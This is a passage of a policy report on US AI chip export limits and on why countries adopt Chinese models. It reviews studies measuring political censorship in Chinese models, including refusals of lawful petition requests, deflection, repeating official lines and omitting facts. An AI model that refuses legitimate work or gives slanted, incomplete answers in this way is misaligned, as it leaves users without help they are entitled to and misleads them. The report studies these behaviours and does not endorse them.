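Training takes more chips, but sometimes fewer than the cap would have allowed. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of American AI policy, notes that estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had in total varied widely. Still, a capped country could have imported enough chips for about 24 clusters the size of the one used for V3.

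The table compares these uses with the cap. The last three rows assume 90-day training runs in which each H100 sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Use | H100s needed (approx.) | Share of a 50,000-chip cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy of a 32-billion-weight model | 1 | 0.002% |
| Running one copy of a trillion-weight model | 16 | 0.03% |
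| A training cluster like DeepSeek-V3's | 2,048 | 4% |
| Training on the scale of Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵ operations) | 4,800 | 10% |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 64% |
| Training on the scale of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | 161,000 | 320% |

The cap would not have stopped a ministry from running Qwen or Llama, or a university from fine-tuning either. It would not even have stopped a national laboratory from training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, although the laboratory would have needed a licence because its cluster would have exceeded the limit for small orders. A country with between a few dozen and a few thousand chips can run a large model but not train one. It would have been far below the cap, and its problem would more likely have been a lack of money or engineers. At about $30,000 per chip, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

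The cap would have constrained a country that wanted to train models as large as the best American ones, or to run agents across its whole economy. It would also have constrained data-centre owners who rent computing power to foreigners, a business that has drawn heavy investment to Malaysia. Downloading Qwen would not have solved the problem for any of these buyers, because they wanted computing power rather than a model.

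This arithmetic treats the country's chips as a single pool, but in practice no government controls them all. Banks, universities and cloud companies would have competed for the same allowance, and a national laboratory might have found much of it already taken. Models are also growing. A copy of Kimi K3 needs three eight-chip servers even though Moonshot compresses the weights to about 4.5 bits each. The chips allowed under a cap set in 2025 would therefore have run fewer copies of the leading open model each year.

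Licence requirements can affect much smaller buyers. The November 2026 rule apparently removed the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. The cap would probably not have affected a Thai hospital group that wanted 16 H100s for its own data centre, but the group now seems to need a licence. For an organisation of that size, an uncertain wait could be a good reason to rent instead.

### The timing of the surge

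The Commerce Department made the Diffusion Rule public on 13 January 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 a week later. Visits to Chinese chatbot sites then rose more than fivefold in two months. The surge followed both events, so its timing alone can't show which one caused it.

The months after the surge are more informative. Until a few days before the compliance deadline in mid-May, governments had good reason to expect the caps to take effect. If fear of the caps had driven the surge, Chinese services should have kept their gains as the deadline approached. Instead, their share of visits fell from 13 per cent in February to about 8 per cent in May, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. The decline looks more like fading curiosity about a new product.

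The 2023 licence requirements provide a second check on timing. They had applied in the Gulf, Central Asia and Vietnam for over a year when R1 came out, yet Wang and Siler-Evans found that in the months before its release, Chinese services had meaningful use only in mainland China and Hong Kong. By 28 January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's store in Vietnam (Luu, 2025, *Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek becomes most downloaded app in Vietnam*). The Chinese product had improved that month, with no change in Vietnam's access to chips.

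Critics of the limits could reply that chip shortages had put growing pressure on countries to adopt Chinese AI since 2023, but that there was no Chinese model worth adopting until R1. That is reasonable. If it is right, countries that needed licences for chips should have turned to Chinese models after R1's release more than similar countries that didn't need licences.

All of this evidence concerns chatbots, whose users rarely know or care how many chips their country may import. The surge is the most visible part of the spread of Chinese models, but chip limits are less likely to explain it than the other parts.

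### Comparing countries

Chinese models also spread among American businesses and Japanese developers, who faced no chip limits, so other causes must be enough on their own to spread these models. The same causes presumably operate in Indonesia and Brazil, and any effect of chip limits there would add to theirs.

Sanctions make the comparison harder to interpret, because the countries facing the strictest chip controls also tend to have little access to American chatbots. A Cuban who can't open a ChatGPT account has a reason to use DeepSeek regardless of Cuba's supply of AI chips.

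Low use of DeepSeek in Tier 1 countries may reflect security warnings or a preference for phones from other makers, rather than easy access to American chips. In many places, DeepSeek's popularity went along with its position as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Three Tier 1 countries, Australia, Germany and the United States, have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, according to the same article.

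Wang and Siler-Evans examined whether price, language support or diplomacy explained adoption, and concluded that none of them explained much of the pattern in visits to chatbot websites. Chinese companies charged developers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices in July 2025, but every major service had a free version, and about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in the number of languages they supported. China had announced AI cooperation earlier than the United States and with more countries, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubted that diplomacy influences which chatbot people use.

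The authors think low quality had held Chinese services back. Once DeepSeek was good enough, the Chinese share of visits rose everywhere, though they leave open why it rose more in some countries than in others. Before R1, national income had almost no correlation with the Chinese share (−0.04). Afterwards, lower income was weakly correlated with a larger Chinese share, even after accounting for each country's earlier share and political freedom.

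They did not test whether access to chips had an effect, though this would be easy to add. A researcher could record whether chip exports to each country had needed licences since 2023, and see whether that helped to predict the share of Chinese models there, after allowing for income, alliances and the availability of American services. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Surveys allow a rough comparison of three countries that faced different chip rules. South Korea was in Tier 1. India was in Tier 2, but its buyers did not need licences under the 2023 rule, while Vietnam's did. If licensing pushed ordinary users towards Chinese AI, Chinese tools should be more popular in Vietnam than in the other two countries. S&P Global (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most used AI tools among online adults in both India and South Korea. They also led in Vietnam, where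 81 per cent used ChatGPT and 51 per cent used Gemini, according to a 2025 survey covered in Viet Nam News' *Vietnamese embrace AI*. The surveys differ in date and method, so small differences would mean little, but the same two American products led in all three countries.

Among other countries, the 2023 licensing rules don't separate high users of Chinese AI from low users. Chip exports to Yemen and Turkmenistan required licences, and Chinese services were popular in both. But Yemen is poor and at war, so its buyers would have imported few advanced chips under any American policy. Exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also required licences, yet neither country was among DeepSeek's ten strongest markets. DeepSeek did well across much of Africa, where the rules did not cover most countries.

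Nor did licensing stop AI use from growing. According to Microsoft, between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using any AI tool rose by about 25 per cent in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which all needed licences. It rose by 36 per cent in Thailand, which did not yet need them, and by 34 per cent in Japan. These are relative increases from different starting points, so they are a poor measure of any harm from licensing. But they fit the idea that people with few chips nearby use services that run on chips elsewhere.

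### American chips that run Chinese models

Choosing a Chinese model doesn't require Chinese hardware, or any hardware in the user's own country. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes how American-owned data centres rent out their chips to companies that sell hosted services. These include the American firms Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which offer Chinese open-weight models to users around the world. In November 2026, at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model.

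The three authors see this as a paradox in a policy that promotes American chips and models together, because every data centre full of Nvidia chips can also run DeepSeek. They conclude that the spread of American infrastructure is helping Chinese models gain users. If they are right, relaxing the chip limits could increase the use of Chinese models, because more providers would have the hardware to run them.

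They do not measure how much of this use would have happened anyway. An additional data centre in Brazil might run mostly American models, or it might take customers from a centre in Texas that already offered DeepSeek. The count of 16 also covers providers, not customers. But it shows that buying American chips does not commit buyers or their customers to American models.

The finding also complicates the case of the Brazilian bank with no chips, which would probably rent them from an American company but could choose a Chinese model from that company's list. A shortage of chips at home favours American cloud services more clearly than American models.

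American hosts may even make Chinese models easier to accept. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who said in 2025 that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the company is Chinese. By publishing its weights, Zhipu lets customers use its models through a company they trust more. Similarly, a Chilean insurer that wouldn't send its files to DeepSeek in Hangzhou might be willing to use DeepSeek's models through Amazon.

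The November 2026 rule does not seem to affect most of this business. It restricts the computing power that data centres supply to Chinese companies, but an American provider that downloads DeepSeek's weights supplies computing power to its own customers. Feldgoise and colleagues support the rule and expect it to help American developers extend their lead, but they think the paradox will remain.

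### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

Critics of the limits also warn that frustrated buyers will turn to Chinese chips. That would require China to have chips to spare, but most of the evidence suggests it has very few.

Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American controls had cut Chinese factories off from the machines other manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips. SMIC could still make Huawei's AI chips with older machines, but this took more steps and ruined more chips. Rhodium cited a Financial Times report that the proportion of these chips that were usable had recently risen from 20 to 40 per cent. Huawei also depended on special memory from South Korea, which it had stockpiled before the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. American policy rested on the assumption that demand within China would absorb whatever SMIC could make. Rhodium thought this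 might prove wrong if production kept improving.

Later accounts still describe a shortage. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. He also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity was still a constraint. In the summer of 2026, CEPA wrote that Huawei could make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories could. Feldgoise and colleagues wrote in November that China could not make enough for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad.

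At Liang's ratio, a country would need about 200,000 Huawei chips to replace 50,000 from Nvidia, or somewhat fewer if Liang was comparing Huawei's chips with an Nvidia model newer than the H100. The Malaysian plan that an official announced and then disowned in 2025 called for 3,000 Huawei servers. With eight chips each, the servers would have matched about 6,000 Nvidia chips, or 12 per cent of Malaysia's cap under the Diffusion Rule.

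China could export AI chips despite a shortage at home. Beijing could decide that using them for a prominent project in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia mattered more than using them in Shenzhen, and a few thousand chips would be enough for an impressive announcement. There is no reliable public count of Huawei's AI chip exports, so small sales could go unnoticed. For now, though, a buyer without American chips can get a Chinese model much more easily than a large number of Chinese chips.

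This may change. Cheung and Wang note that when developers publish a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware for it directly. Liang told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage from its widely used software. Better software would make Huawei's chips easier to sell abroad, but it would not increase the number SMIC can make.

### The reply from expected restrictions

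Critics can answer the evidence on timing with the insurance argument, that fear of losing supply later matters more than any present shortage. A Malaysian official who decided in 2025 not to rely on American chips would have had reason to worry. Washington dropped the caps, but eighteen months later it imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia.

Chip limits may also make governments doubt whether they can count on American services. Cheung and Wang describe an argument by Chinese legal scholars that the owner of a closed model can cut off its users at any time, and that only having the weights removes this risk. The scholars had China in mind, but an official in Jakarta could similarly reason that if Washington holds back chips, it might one day hold back access to models too. The Diffusion Rule's controls on closed weights would have supported that conclusion.

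This is the strongest version of the case that chip policy affects the choice of model, and data on chatbots can't refute it. But it also predicts other behaviour. The obvious first move for a government that expects a shortage is to buy more American chips while it can. It might also download the best open weights from several countries, including the United States.

Daniels and Dohmen (2026), who want to limit China's influence, recommend in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that Washington recalibrate its export controls, support American open models and encourage firms to release them under permissive licences. More and better American open models would most directly help a developer who wants model weights to adapt. Export controls would matter more to that developer's employer if it were planning a data centre.

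### A test in five countries

The November 2026 rule makes a better test possible because it changed access to chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but not in many neighbouring countries. Researchers can compare which models each group of countries chose before and after the rule.

Suppose Chinese weights were the base for 30 per cent of new public-sector AI projects in the five countries before the rule and 45 per cent two years later. If the share rose from 30 to 40 per cent in comparable countries over the same period, the rule could account for only about 5 percentage points of the 15-point rise. The other 10 would come from whatever made Chinese models more popular everywhere, such as better quality or lower prices.

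The Philippines would be a natural comparison for Indonesia, and Mexico or Colombia for Brazil. Vietnam would be useful too, since it needed licences both before and after. Researchers would need records of which base models ministries, banks and universities use, and where they run them. Model cards and public tenders would supply some of this.

The comparison also has to distinguish the use of Chinese models from the use of Chinese infrastructure. If the critics are right, domestic organisations in the five countries should move towards Chinese weights or cloud companies faster than similar organisations elsewhere. If chip scarcity mainly leads buyers to rent computing power, American cloud companies should gain customers. Both could happen at once, with more Malaysian firms using Qwen on American servers. That would support the claim that chip limits spread Chinese models, but not the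 fear that they spread Chinese hardware.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick singled out the five countries for their risk of diversion, so they are not a random sample. Countries with that risk may already have had closer business ties with China, and so might have adopted more Chinese models even without the rule. Researchers should check whether adoption in the two groups was changing at the same rate before the rule. Ideally, they would start with data from before March 2026, because some buyers may already have reacted to the draft rule on worldwide permits.

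Countries outside the five may also fear the rule, because the commerce secretary can add them to the list. A Philippine ministry might start to hedge by adopting Chinese models even though its own chip supply is unchanged. Comparing the five with other countries would then understate the rule's effect. Comparing organisations within one country would help, because American-owned companies in Malaysia can avoid the licence requirement that Malaysian-owned ones face. If both kinds of company moved towards Chinese models at the same pace, the difficulty of getting a licence would be an unlikely cause.

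Developers can change models within months, so the first signs could appear in model cards during 2027. Decisions about data centres will take longer to appear. Much will also depend on how the Commerce Department handles licence applications, since a buyer who gets a licence in three weeks has little reason to change its plans.

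## What Chinese models refuse or distort on political subjects

Critics of the chip limits warn that countries that adopt Chinese models will get Chinese censorship with them. Researchers have tested Chinese models for censorship since 2023, mostly by asking Chinese and American models the same political questions. They generally agree that Chinese models behave differently on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Their estimates of how often this happens range from about 2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, because they count different behaviours and choose their questions differently.

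### Four kinds of evasion

Open refusals are the easiest to recognise. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

A model can also deflect a request, which looks more helpful than refusing it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for help organising a lawful petition. Kimi gave them a practical plan when the petition concerned a Canadian city. When they changed the place names to Chinese cities, it replied that citizens could express their opinions in accordance with the law, and pointed to official channels.

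A model can also repeat an official line. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and explained nothing about the movement.

The fourth behaviour is omission. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe a Chinese model's answer to a question about internet censorship. The model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

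An omission counts as censorship only if the model has the missing facts. Researchers can check this by reading the reasoning that models such as R1 write out before their final answer, or by altering the model itself. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed an internal signal for political sensitivity from four models. Three of them then gave accurate answers, so they must already have had the facts.

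In other cases, the cause of a false answer is harder to judge. Pan and Xu recorded a Chinese model describing Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The model may have been trained to avoid the subject, or its training data may have contained too little about him, since decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language text that developers use.

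### The rules behind the behaviour

China regulates chatbots as an extension of its internet censorship, in which companies do most of the censoring. In July 2023 the government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

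Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before a company launches one, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. According to a Carnegie Endowment account cited by Pan and Xu, the regulator's audits focused strongly on how models answered politically sensitive questions. Under Article 21, companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

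A company risks a penalty if its model gives a banned answer, but only annoys a user if the model refuses a harmless question. Liu and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may lead companies to restrict more than the state's own censors would. A possible example is DeepSeek's refusal to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect it refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

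The rules are a plausible cause of the censorship, but nobody has isolated their effect. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality or caution can't explain the whole gap on the sensitive ones. A version of the Chinese model ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect refused 10 per cent of their questions in Chinese, compared with 32 to 60 per cent for the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less often.

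### Filters around a model and training inside it

A company can meet some of these requirements with a filter between the user and the model. In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara sent R1 questions on 646 topics through DeepSeek's own API (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). The API rejected four of them with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned an empty reply to another eight. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Chinese services sometimes ended conversations and deleted them entirely.

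Downloaded weights come without such filters, but under the Measures, companies are also expected to prevent banned content by retraining their models. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when they ran it outside DeepSeek's service. On Microsoft's cloud, they also tested V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored its answers to only 13.4 per cent of the questions R1 had censored. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's choices during training added to the censorship in R1.

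*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Researchers compared the internal workings of different models and found a feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that they associate with Chinese government positions. To measure its effect, they strengthened and weakened it while asking 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet, Hong Kong and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Because the feature is in the models' weights, it does not come from a filter on a company's server.

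How researchers ran a model therefore matters to anyone planning to download it. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs the downloaded weights of Chinese models on its own servers, so its results exclude the developer's filters. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals, so their figures combine censorship by the model and by the platform.

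### Why the estimates differ so much

Pan and Xu put 145 questions to nine models, 100 times each. The questions were about events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of them and Baichuan, another Chinese model, 60 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

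Qiu and colleagues found far fewer refusals. They took their 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted by Chinese censors, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. Twelve replies (1.9 per cent) were blocked or empty, and only these counted as refusals. For another 72 topics (11.1 per cent), R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Refusals and omissions together were most common on legal institutions, politics and history. The researchers found neither kind on technology, the environment or 20 control topics unrelated to China.

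To estimate what R1 had left out of its answers, the researchers had V3 write new ones from R1's reasoning. On 52 topics about specific events, V3's answer contained the word "transparency" and R1's did not. V3 is also somewhat censored, so this method probably misses some omissions.

Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3 per cent of them and openly refused the other 2.7 per cent. These figures show how R1 censors but not how often, because the set includes only questions it censored. The researchers then used another model to write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90 per cent of the questions on another 20.

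Much of the difference between the two studies of R1 probably comes from what they count. An answer that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword check, but Naseh and colleagues would classify it as censored. Neither study estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship, because both tested subjects that Chinese censors were already known to suppress.

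### From refusals to official lines

Counting refusals may become less useful as the models change. Frank tested nine small open-weight models from five companies and scored their answers for slant from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for pure party talking points. In one model family, evidently Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while the slant scores rose to the top of the scale. A ministry that tested the newest of these models only for refusals would miss the censorship.

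An answer that repeats the Chinese government's line can also do more harm than a refusal. Students know to look elsewhere when a model refuses to answer, but they may not realise that anything is missing from a fluent paragraph about Xinjiang.

The companies' models differ. When Frank asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, one produced propaganda, one gave the facts, one invented an account and one deflected. Frank also screened 46 models with pairs of similar questions about China and other countries. One pair matched the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University in Ohio, and another matched Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Only a few Chinese models treated the Chinese subjects differently, and none of the leading Western models did. An earlier screen with eight questions had suggested that the problem was widespread,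 but most of the effect disappeared when Frank used 32.

### Requests about China and about other countries

For a September 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests for practical help, all lawful and non-violent. Each request concerned China, another country or an invented place, supported or opposed the government on some policy, and asked for help either with organising other people or with researching and writing alone. Because the rest of the wording stayed nearly the same, a difference in refusals must come from whichever of these three features changed.

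The table shows the share of these requests that the models openly refused in English. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Models | Requests about China | Requests about another country | Requests about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
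| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise the government. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 41.7 per cent of requests for criticism alone. Earlier research similarly found that censors on Chinese social media tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

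The models are less selective than those censors, since they still refused about four in ten requests for criticism that involved nobody else. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time. The refusals were therefore not caused by mistaking criticism for organising.

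For middle powers, the 24 per cent refusal rate for other countries may matter more than the 86 per cent for China. Local taxes in Brazil are not a subject that Beijing is known to censor. But if the result holds there, a Chinese model would still refuse about a quarter of requests for help with a petition about them, while the American models would refuse almost none. The foreign cities in the experiment were mostly in Europe and North America, so refusals could be more or less common for São Paulo or Jakarta.

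Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Requests to organise people again led to many more refusals, but the gap between China and other countries shrank by about 42 percentage points. This was partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, in 23 per cent of political answers compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting deflections as refusals still did not remove the difference between the languages. The Chinese-language results are preliminary.

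### Languages other than Chinese and English

How a model answers in Spanish, Arabic or Malay matters more to most adopters than how it answers in Chinese. CAISI has published some of the few figures. It asks a model political questions and compares each answer with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score is the average share of those points that the answers agree with, not the share of answers that are censored. A model that agreed with one talking point out of four in every answer would score 25 per cent.

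In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. It showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about as high as that of R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The two evaluations' scores are not comparable because CAISI expanded its set of questions after the DeepSeek evaluation.

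Naseh and colleagues also found less censorship in some other languages. R1 had censored all 10,030 of their questions in English, but when they translated the questions, it censored 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek may have put less emphasis on these languages in training.

By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers about 30 topics, reports that DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Its results are for chatbots, whose filters may work in every language. That could explain why they differ from CAISI's results for downloaded weights.

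*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) even found that some Chinese models did worse in English. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Ko argues that this pattern suggests deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. A difference of four answers is weak evidence for that claim. Kimi K2.5 and an older Qwen model each differed by only one answer between languages, and Qwen3 Max failed every question in both. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text.

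The measures in the table differ, so its figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and measure | Chinese | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking: party talking points agreed with (CAISI) | About 26% | 7% | Minimal in Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V3.1: answers with misleading party narratives (TechRepublic) | 12% | 5% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1: selected questions censored (Naseh and colleagues) | 99.6% | All, by selection | Korean 81%, Farsi 61% |
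| DeepSeek's chat model: Taiwan questions failed (Ko) | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Not tested |
| Four Chinese models: political answers that deflect (Liu and colleagues) | 23% | 2% | Not tested |

There appear to be no comparable tests of Chinese models in Malay, Indonesian, Portuguese, Hindi or Swahili. The Spanish and Arabic results give some reason to expect less censorship in those five languages, but the Korean results show that it can remain common outside Chinese and English. The Chinese results also matter outside China, since many people in Singapore and Malaysia use Chinese every day.

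### Disputes that concern other countries

Most of the tests ask about China's internal affairs and Taiwan. An Indian or Malaysian ministry would have more reason to worry about how the models answer questions on the disputed Himalayan border or the South China Sea, and there is much less evidence on those subjects. Just Security warns that Chinese models present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact even when users run them locally. Naseh and colleagues found that international affairs involving China were the most common subject of the questions R1 censored, though this partly reflects which questions they collected.

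The language of a question about a border dispute may affect an AI model's answer as much as the model's origin does. Ko cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which models favoured India when asked about such disputes in Hindi and China when asked in Chinese. A model could favour India in Hindi because it learned from Indian newspapers, without any instruction from its developer.

Tests on the war in Ukraine have produced similar results. CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, when asked about the killings in Bucha, acknowledged international concerns only vaguely and added that China had always supported peace and dialogue. Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Chinese models may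 therefore also repeat other governments' official positions, at least when users write in those governments' languages.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four American models rated the acceptability of people's conduct in various scenarios. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the language was Mandarin and the scenario involved corruption or governance. The difference was modest, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

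### American models on the same tests

American models also refuse some political requests, though the tests usually find them less censored on China. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 22.9 per cent of requests about China and almost none about anywhere else. One possible reason is that organising people in China can endanger the user, but the experiment does not show why the models refused.

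The same researchers compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 percentage points more on the political requests than on the others. With only eight models, chance could easily produce this difference, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models. The evidence that Chinese models refuse more because a request concerns China is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they refuse more political requests in general.

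Ko found that several Western models also did worse on questions about Taiwan in Chinese than in English, and suspects that text from mainland China influenced their training. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages, so this influence is avoidable.

On other subjects, the American models' own leanings are easier to see. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official UN languages, including Arabic and Spanish, and measured how favourable each description was. They found differences between models from Western countries, China, Russia and the Arab world. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models differed by whether they were aimed at users abroad or at home.

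A government that switches from an American to a Chinese model therefore exchanges one set of political leanings for another. The two are not equivalent, because Chinese law requires companies to suppress particular facts and opinions, while no comparable law requires the American models' leanings. But a Saudi or Indonesian ministry may object more to an American model's answers on social questions than to a Chinese model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

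### Who decides what counts as correct

Many of the tests come from people with a stake in the result. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek because the Action Plan required it to. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that the DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". An organisation whose job is to find Chinese propaganda is unlikely to look as hard for American equivalents. Its measurements can still be accurate, and the scores for individual languages are more informative than the overall comparison.

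Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. To pass a question in Ko's test, a model must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and any answer containing the phrase "One China principle" fails automatically. A model could therefore fail by accurately describing Beijing's position. Most governments, including those of Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, so a Brazilian official who stated Brazil's position might fail too.

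NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese chatbots on pro-Beijing claims that it judged false. The chatbots failed to provide accurate information 60 per cent of the time in English and Mandarin (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate*). One of the claims was that "Taiwan is a part of China", a disputed political position. Another was that there is no such thing as a Taiwanese president, which is easier to check because Taiwan elects one.

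Pan and Xu's accuracy test avoids most of this difficulty. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, must say that she is a journalist who was arrested, and people can agree on that whatever they think of China's political system.

The choice of test questions can inflate a measure of political censorship. In January 2025 the AI security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and concluded that it followed the Communist Party's restrictions, according to The Washington Times (2025). Naseh and colleagues later examined a public set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, apparently the same one. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, because many were requests for harmful help that any careful model would decline.

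Researchers often use AI models to score the answers, which adds another source of error. Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did. AI judges do better on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a response is a refusal. In a study by Liu and colleagues, their decisions on this closely matched those of two human coders on a sample of 480 responses. Scores for subtle slant therefore deserve less trust than counts of open refusals, even though slant may be the more common form of censorship.

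### The newest models

Published tests lag behind the models that countries are now considering. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer, but neither report includes a censorship score. Recent models with published results include Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, which Liu and colleagues tested through the model developers' services or similar hosts. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, seems to have no comparable results.

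Just Security wrote in August 2026 that CAISI had found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party than the last, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's published scores do not show a steady rise. As of December 2025, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested was R1-0528, released that May, even though CAISI had also tested DeepSeek V3.1, released that August. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, only matched R1-0528 in Chinese and was less censored in English. CAISI may have unpublished results that support the claim.

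## Whether censorship survives retraining by new users

Most of these tests used Chinese models as released, but adopters can change a model before using it. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this removes the censorship. Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official Chinese slant. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers and found that the censorship did not carry over, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

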